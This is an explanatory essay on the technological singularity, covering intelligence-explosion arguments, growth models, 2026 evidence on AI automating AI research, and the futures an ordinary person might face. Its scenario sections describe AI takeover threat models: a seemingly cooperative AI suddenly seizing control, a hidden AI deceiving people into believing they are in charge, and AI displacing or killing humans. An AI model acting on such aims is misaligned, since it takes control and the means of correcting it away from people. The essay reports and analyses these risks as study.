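# The technological singularity and what it could mean for the people who live through it

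## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which earlier experience is a poor guide. In most versions, it begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a simple model stops working, such as the centre of a black hole. Writers disagree about whether the technological singularity will happen, how fast it would go, and how it would affect the people alive at the time. Predictions for those people range from extinction to lives of thousands of years, and some authors treat both as possible.

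### From Good to Kurzweil

Most later writers build on an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

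Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. An earlier writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might instead become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether its owners should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

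*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

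Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind when he used the word. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the event, and he listed four ways to get it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break with the past because of how problem-solving had already sped up during evolution. Animals solve many problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran such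 trials faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.

Vinge used the word "singularity" strictly. If hardware stopped improving because nobody managed to automate its design, the result might be a golden age of powerful machines and also an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Vinge would not have called that a singularity, however rich people became.

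Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the idea its most popular form. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". His account centres on people merging with their machines. Tiny robots work inside bodies and brains, and in time most "human" intelligence is no longer biological. In a question-and-answer text about the book, though, Kurzweil calls this merger "just the precursor" to the singularity itself, which comes when nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself in faster and faster cycles. He put the singularity at around 2045, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, and human-level machine intelligence at 2029, according to the author's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*.

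Vinge and Kurzweil describe rather different prospects for people alive during the singularity. In Kurzweil's account, people join the process and change with it. Vinge allowed for that, but he also expected some people, whom he called "stay-behinds", to remain as they are while other minds run the world.

### Three senses of one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine uses of the word "singularity". Three matter most here: a growth curve that goes to infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote), a limit on prediction, and a turning point in who or what directs history. People often treat these as one idea, but a future can have any one of them without the other two.

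Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people make more inventions and more inventions feed more people, while output per person stays at subsistence level. On paper, population goes to infinity at a finite date, but there are no superhuman minds and people still run everything. Anyone who has the equation can forecast the whole course of growth until food or land runs out and the model fails.

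The future could become unpredictable without explosive growth or clever machines. For example, weapons of mass destruction might spread to many small groups, a danger that Vinge took seriously in 1998. Nobody could then predict the next ten years, even if economic output stagnated and every computer remained a tool.

Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", which is a turning point alone. Human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so nothing accelerates, but machines eventually overtake people. Anyone who has measured the rate of increase can predict the year. If the makers have also fixed and published the machines' aims, the broad course of events afterwards is foreseeable too, although people no longer direct it.

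The easiest meaning of "singularity" to give up is infinite progress. Sandberg found few if any authors who think it plausible, and Vinge, in his 1998 comments, denied that anything in his singularity becomes infinite. Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological change is exponential, and that most people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line. But an exponential has a finite value on every date. It also has no special bend, because the "knee" that Kurzweil believes we are near moves when one redraws the graph on a different scale.

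The strong forms of the remaining ideas also conflict with each other, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is claiming to foresee what such minds will do, and assuming that they will not speed up those trends. The milder claims are broadly compatible: change feeds on itself, smarter minds would make a stranger world, and smarter minds could build still smarter ones.

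The definition at the head of this section therefore includes the turning point and a weak form of the prediction limit, but not infinity. Current usage is looser. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, but described it as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. Taken at face value, that description fits none of the three senses.

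### How much can anyone foresee?

In its strong form, the prediction limit means that nobody can foresee anything about the world after the singularity. If that were true, this inquiry would have to end, because nobody could say anything about a particular person in that world, including whether she is alive. There would also be no reason to start the process one way rather than another, since no choice made now would have foreseeable effects.

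Vinge's essay gave the strong form its best-known image, "an opaque wall across the future", which he said science-fiction writers were the first to run into. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that you must play at its level to know where it will move. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turned this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a machine smarter than any human, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the machine. This contradicts the premise that the machine is smarter than any human, so she cannot predict its decisions accurately.

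The proof rules out only exact and complete prediction, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that better-than-random forecasts remain possible. Deep Blue's developers could not predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win. When a player is strong enough, an observer becomes less sure of its moves but more sure of the result, which some AI researchers call "Vingean uncertainty". This confidence about the result depends on knowing the player's goal, which is easy with a chess program but may be the hardest thing to find out about a machine that acts in the whole world.

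Vinge was willing to defend a weaker version of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's essay and invited 34 people to comment, of whom 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge was used to hearing that machines would never think, but this group objected most often to the claim about unknowability. He replied that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he was prepared to rest his case on a mild one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In later mailing list posts under the heading *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and Vinge wrote that he liked to speculate about the world after the singularity. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", an abrupt change, from a "soft takeoff",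 a slow one. He thought that in a soft takeoff, trying to imagine superhumans in advance would be a matter of life and death.

Physical limits still support the most reliable inferences about the future. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach in time *t* is at most 4π*c*³*t*³/3, where *c* is the speed of light. Sandberg concludes that exponential growth in anything made of matter must eventually slow to cubic growth. He also cites a bound on information, by which a system of one kilogram and one metre can hold about 10⁴³ bits. These limits are extremely high by present standards, but the stock of matter and energy at any given date is still finite, and what one person holds another does not. People will therefore still face the question of how to divide it, however much progress they make. One can object that a tenth-century scholar would have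 misjudged the limits of the possible, and that we may be doing the same. The objection is strongest where knowledge is thin, as with human psychology, and much weaker in well-tested chemistry, where it would be astonishing if a cleverer mind turned lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

Incentives can still help predict what happens after the singularity, but under more conditions. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in the 1998 debate that if several independent agents compete after the singularity, economic reasoning should predict some of what they do. Bostrom suspected that there might be only one agent, in which case there would be no competition to reason from. He thought the first superhuman minds would still be broadly predictable, because people will make them and can influence what they value. That is true only if the makers succeed in giving them the intended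 values. Even without knowing how the machines work inside, we can still ask whether those who hold power would gain or lose by keeping an ordinary person fed, housed and alive.

We can also reason from what technology permits, as Vinge did throughout the essay that made the wall famous. He wrote that lifetimes might last as long as the universe, that minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, that human-level minds might serve as components in larger machines, and that humanity might die out. We can't infer from these possibilities what anyone will actually do. A treatment that halts ageing would increase how long a person could live, but whether she gets it depends on other things.

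Nobody can predict the order of events in a singularity, or describe inventions that depend on facts no human knows. Some winning strategies might look senseless to us even after we had glimpsed them. Forecasts based on past frequencies also become less reliable. People normally guess how a single life will go using life tables, the usual return on a university degree and the historical rate at which states collapse, but these figures are only a good guide if the conditions that produced them still hold. We can outline a range of outcomes for a person and say what would push her towards one end of it, but we have only weak grounds for predicting where in that range she will end up.

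### Terms that are easy to confuse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes it similarly, and Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older name for the same idea. Running a human-level mind very fast may not be enough to make it superintelligent. Vinge called such a mind "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at a single human insight.

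An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Good's requirement that a machine be "docile enough" was an early version of the first definition. A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second, for example by faithfully carrying out a tyrant's wishes.

Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. AGI could exist for some time before that, because a machine that matches a clerk might cost more than her salary, and one that can only think cannot do a plumber's work. B. V. Bowden made a related argument on British television in 1962, saying that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that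 one could probably have an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

### The question

A singularity may not affect everyone equally. Vinge hoped that people who stayed unaltered would at least be treated benignly, and he reported a reviewer's worry that machines which amplify the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". In 1998 he imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block.

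The question here is how widely a person's possible futures differ, and why, given that such a period begins in their lifetime. It doesn't cover how probable the singularity is or which of those futures is most likely.

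## How an intelligence explosion would work, and how fast

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify how much each machine would improve on the last or how long each improvement would take. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps, and economists and AI researchers have since tried to quantify them.

### Three premises and the objections to them

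Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, by which Chalmers means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if no one alive today lives to see a superintelligence.

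Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a physical system whose parts follow laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The main objection is that the brain does something no machine can copy. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that thinking relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave exactly like a real one and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. An opponent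 can still claim that something nonphysical steers human behaviour and that nobody can build a substitute for it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but doesn't consider the matter settled.

The second premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible, since researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Having children isn't, and neither is brain emulation on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

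An opponent of the second premise can reply that humans are already near the top of the scale. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter takes the idea of a limit more seriously in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no amount of computing power can improve on. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a formal version of this definition also has a maximum score, reached by an ideal agent that no real computer could run. He doubts that people are near the maximum but can't rule it out.

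The third premise, the explosion itself, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers who started the process. But returns might diminish. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began.

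Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He answers that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence about returns far above human intelligence, because it comes only from differences between humans.

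Even if the ability to design AI exploded, other abilities might not. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to rise with design ability than the capacity to be happy is. He also thinks that if the explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, decide not to build the next generation of AI.

### The growth equation

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, reviews the mathematics of the third premise. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, a common approach is to let *A* stand for the capability of AI and to assume that

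d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the rate at which capability grows, *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed, and *r* measures how strongly further progress depends on current capability. If *r* is 0, *A* rises in a straight line. If *r* is between 0 and 1, *A* accelerates but more slowly than an exponential. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* follows a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date.

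If *k* = 1 per year and *A* starts at 1, then *A* = *e*ᵗ when *r* = 1. When *r* = 2, *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches one year.

| Value of *r* | *A* after 0.5 years | *A* after 0.9 years | *A* after 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

After six months the four curves are still close together, and someone with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for another. The date of the asymptote is also very sensitive to *r*. With these values of *k* and *A* it comes after 1/(*r* − 1) years, which would be ten years if *r* were 1.1.

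In some recent models, the exponent *r* comes from the economist Charles Jones's equation for research. Jones assumed that the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, and on existing technology raised to the power 1 − β. Here λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. If the researchers are AI systems and *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power, a fixed stock of computers can run a number of researchers proportional to *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress heads for an asymptote if λ is greater than β, that is, if the growing workforce more than makes up for the dwindling supply of easy ideas.

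All this assumes that capability has a natural scale. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that it may not, because exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of chess players. But Ord points out that Elo is itself a logarithm, and that the odds of a program beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. A vertical asymptote is more robust, because if *A* goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

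However, some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks a popular measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task that an AI system can complete, could also become infinite in a system that still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

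### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of *A*, and that it fails for other functions. His example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Here *A* at time *t* equals its starting value raised to the power *e*ᵗ. If *A* starts at 2.72, it is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. It eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. With *r* = 2 and the same starting value, *A* would become infinite in under five months.

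The two cases differ in whether *A* reaches infinity in a finite time, which it must do for an asymptote to exist. If *A* grows in small, equal steps, the time each step takes is its size divided by the speed of growth at that value of *A*. When the speed is *A*², these times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total, but when it is *A* log *A*, they shrink too slowly and the total is infinite.

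Growth like *A* log *A* might occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as that number rose. Ord admits that this kind of growth falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth towards an asymptote, and that slightly stronger diminishing returns would move a process out of that range. His more important result concerns the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the "generation time".

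The differential equations treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in generations, because someone has to design, train and deploy each successor before it can contribute. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. Ord proves that there can be an asymptote only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains add up without limit.

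The gains can be tiny and still produce an asymptote, as when the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, because the loop times have a finite sum and the gains do not. If the *n*th loop instead takes 1/*n* years, there is no asymptote even if each loop multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modeled what would happen if AI systems did the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast and need only one year for the second. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so in the model computer speed grows without limit within four years. But chip factories take time to build, and a training run for a leading AI model can take three months or more. To a researcher thinking ten times as fast as a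 person, a three-month wait would feel like two and a half years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the alternative he sketches, progress might start out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation times shrink and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once generation times can't shrink further, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could be well below the physical limits of intelligence, for instance because training data on some subjects is missing.

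This pattern resembles Hanson's history of economic growth, which Hutter summarises. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that another such change could make it double every month or even every week. If it doubled every month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, without becoming infinite at any finite date.

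### Feedback through the rest of the economy

AI research affects other parts of the economy and depends on them. Better software can help design better chips, and income from AI can pay for more computers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35155, 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several sectors that raise each other's productivity. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

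*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates their condition in a compact mathematical form. It starts with a list of everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, computers and data. For each pair of items, an elasticity gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in one would speed up growth in the other. These elasticities form a table of numbers (a matrix), and growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that captures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

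Suppose there are two sectors, software and hardware. In each, a 1% advance speeds up further advances in the same sector by only 0.5%, so either sector alone would grow ever more slowly relative to its size. If a 1% advance in either sector also speeds up the other by 0.6%, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the two together accelerate. An observer who looked at each sector separately would wrongly conclude that an explosion was impossible.

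In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model goes to infinity. If Ord is right about generation times, real growth would diverge from the model before then, so the result is better read as a warning that growth could become very fast than as a date for a specific event. Tasks that resist automation could also slow growth, although Davidson and colleagues find that they don't prevent the explosion if the other tasks are automated quickly enough.

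### The evidence in late 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all their technical work.

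It's hard to tell what these figures mean for the pace of progress. The companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind the 26%. Code is only one input to research, and a company that writes more of it may not learn more. Chan and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

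An outside test points to the same gap between engineering and research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. An AI-written paper has also passed anonymous peer review at a workshop, but such review depends a good deal on luck, so grading by people who had already worked on the same question is more informative.

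The people who build these systems also disagree. Of 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group broadly expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

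Researchers have also tried to measure the loop directly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates, based on historical data, of the "returns to research effort" in three areas of AI. They also call this quantity *r*, and the dividing line is again 1, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

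Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and nobody knows whether these need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Data may also run short in fields such as biology, where a system can't check its answers as quickly as it can in mathematics and programming.

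Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. If that is right, AI is speeding up AI research, but the process would lose momentum if people stopped adding researchers and computers. This is compatible with the higher estimates of *r*, because those describe what would happen after full automation. The 9% figure also appears to be rising, so this conclusion may not hold for long.

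The speedup might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Most people would then notice far less change than the AI companies would.

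Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak returns may later become strong, or the reverse. The evidence from late 2026 is consistent with both continued fast progress and much faster progress.

### What the pace means for a person

Ord warns that slower kinds of growth aren't necessarily safe. If automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A student would see 40 years' worth of progress during a four-year degree. Parliaments, courts and professional bodies would also struggle to keep up, since most of their procedures run at human speed.

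Some things would speed up more than others. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design either, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence might both run at machine speed. New medical treatments and other benefits could also arrive years or decades sooner, although experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow much technology outside computing even if AI were superhuman.

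A faster pace could also widen the gap between competitors. A company six months behind the leader is now behind by six months' worth of progress. If the leader becomes ten times as fast first, then in the next six months it would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival would make six months' worth. The gap would shrink if methods leaked or rivals copied them. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. Much of the race might therefore be hidden from outsiders, who might learn about the acceleration only from its effects.

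Hutter compares how an intelligence explosion would look to a society of software minds and to biological humans who watch it without speeding up themselves. If the software minds and their whole virtual environment speed up at the same rate, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. The humans see the software society speed up until they can't follow it. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually the activity may look like random noise to them. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone experiencing it as one.

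The effect of an intelligence explosion on the people outside it depends on whether the machines take over more matter. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers, and people have to compete with them for resources. Hutter expects the people to lose, and to be unable to flee for long. He assumes that the software minds compete freely for resources and that humans have no control over them, so his conclusion wouldn't apply to machines that reliably protected people. According to Hutter, the computer industry of 2012 was already growing in both ways, with faster computers and more of them.

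## Shared fate and individual fate: describing the range of outcomes

A person's fate in a singularity has two parts. The shared outcome is the same for everyone in a given future. If an engineered virus kills everyone, for example, being rich makes no difference. The individual position differs between people in that future, and includes what a person owns, whether she can get a new medical treatment and how much political influence she has.

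We can measure both shared and individual fate by scoring how well each life goes from the start of the singularity onwards. The average score in a future measures the shared outcome, and the gap between a person's own score and that average measures her individual position. A person can often improve her position by saving money or moving to another country, but she can rarely do much about the shared outcome without the help of millions of others. It therefore matters to her whether the shared outcome or her individual position varies more.

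### Six futures for an ordinary person

Imagine a forty-year-old nurse with a rented flat, some savings and no connection to any AI company. Her possible futures fall into six groups.

The worst outcome for nearly everyone is extinction, and the nurse's savings and citizenship wouldn't protect her from it. A misaligned AI might kill all humans, or people might do it themselves with weapons that AI helped them design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very fast progress could bring.

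Under AI rule, she survives, but AI systems make the important decisions and people can't take back control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A single system that had seemed cooperative might suddenly take over, or people might hand over economic, political and social functions one by one until they had none left. Her life could be comfortable or wretched, depending on the AI systems' goals and the resources needed to keep people alive.

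Under rule by a few people, those few control the most capable AI and, through it, everyone else. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain this control. On this view, automated AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close, and the leader then develops weapons that can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The nurse may still be well fed, but the rulers can take away what she has whenever they choose.

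A future of abundance with large inequality has no such rulers. Machines produce far more than the whole economy does today, and most of that output goes to whoever owned the right assets at the right time. The nurse might live better than she does now while owning a millionth of what the richest people own.

If people share the abundance widely, differences in what they own matter much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there could be enough to give everyone a way of life that today's billionaires would envy, as well as medicine that drastically lengthens healthy life.

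Finally, the explosion may not happen. In this outcome, AI takes over many tasks, but states and markets remain recognisable. Amadori and colleagues call this expectation the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters disagree about how many jobs will disappear, but even those who expect nearly all to go think people will still take part in the economy as owners of capital and consumers. The nurse's prospects then depend mostly on familiar things, such as her health, her employer and the country she lives in.

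Some of these groups describe who has power and others describe who has goods, so they would overlap without a rule for sorting them. For example, a dictator could give every citizen a villa. Here, that world counts as rule by a few if nobody could stop the dictator from taking the villas back. The nurse might also experience several of these futures in turn, such as ten years of slow change, then thirty of abundance, then extinction.

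### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve "aftermath scenarios", possible states of the world after people have built superintelligence or failed to. If the six groups are complete, each scenario should fit into one of them.

| Tegmark's scenario | What happens | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, machines and mixtures of the two live side by side under property rights | Abundance with large inequality |
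| Egalitarian utopia | They live side by side without private property, on a guaranteed income | Abundance widely shared |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules that most people accept | AI rule |
| Protector god | A hidden AI helps people while letting them feel in control | AI rule |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo | AI rule |
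| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Depends on who controls it |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Slow change |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research that would lead to superintelligence | Rule by a few people |
| Reversion | Society goes back to pre-industrial technology | None fits well |
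| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans | Extinction |
| Descendants | AI replaces humans but lets them leave gracefully | Extinction or AI rule |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before they build superintelligence | Extinction |

Most of the scenarios fit, but three are hard to classify. In "Descendants", the human species ends, yet the people alive at the start may live full and pleasant lives while machines take the place of their children. A historian of the species would call that extinction, but for the nurse it is closer to a gentle form of AI rule. One therefore has to sort futures by what happens to individual people rather than to humanity as a whole.

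Survival is not always part of the shared outcome. In "Zookeeper," the AI keeps only some humans. If it kills the rest, whether a person lives is part of her individual position, and may depend on something as arbitrary as where she was standing.

"Reversion" shows that the last of the six groups is too narrow. Obstacles in the technology may prevent an explosion, or people may prevent it, which they could do by giving up much of the technology they already have. The nurse would then lose modern medicine. It seems best to keep "slow change" for futures in which ordinary technology survives, and to treat a deliberate return to older technology as a rare seventh case.

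The three doctrines are a useful second check because they describe what experts expect, not just what is possible. Extinction and AI rule both fall under what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine", rule by a few under the dominance doctrine, and slow change under the replacement doctrine. Widely shared abundance has no doctrine of its own and appears only as a hope, held by the optimists of the replacement doctrine and by those who want a coalition of democracies to win the race and then share the benefits.

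### Is it all or nothing?

Many people who expect superintelligence think that four of the six futures hardly matter. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a common view in this group is that everything depends on alignment. On this view, humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and use AI to solve all its other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* as one source of the view.

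The argument for expecting a very good or very bad outcome begins with control. People could not regain control from a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with their interests, so they could not correct a failure later. Yudkowsky adds that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one, such as boredom, could ruin the result. An AI built to pursue pleasure but not variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If near misses are that bad, few outcomes would be partial successes. If people did succeed, they would have an AI better than any human at curing diseases, drafting treaties and running an economy, so poverty would be unlikely to persist for lack of ideas.

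If this is right, the nurse has little reason to think about her individual position, because she and the banker across the street will either both lose everything or both have more than they could use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that alignment is only one of several "grand challenges", their term for developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. Another is a takeover by humans, since a superintelligence that obeys its owner is also the best tool a would-be dictator could have. Others include new weapons, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

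The paper predicts that these decisions will come fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. It concludes that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

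Human deliberation would not speed up to match the pace of invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a normal century of invention in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

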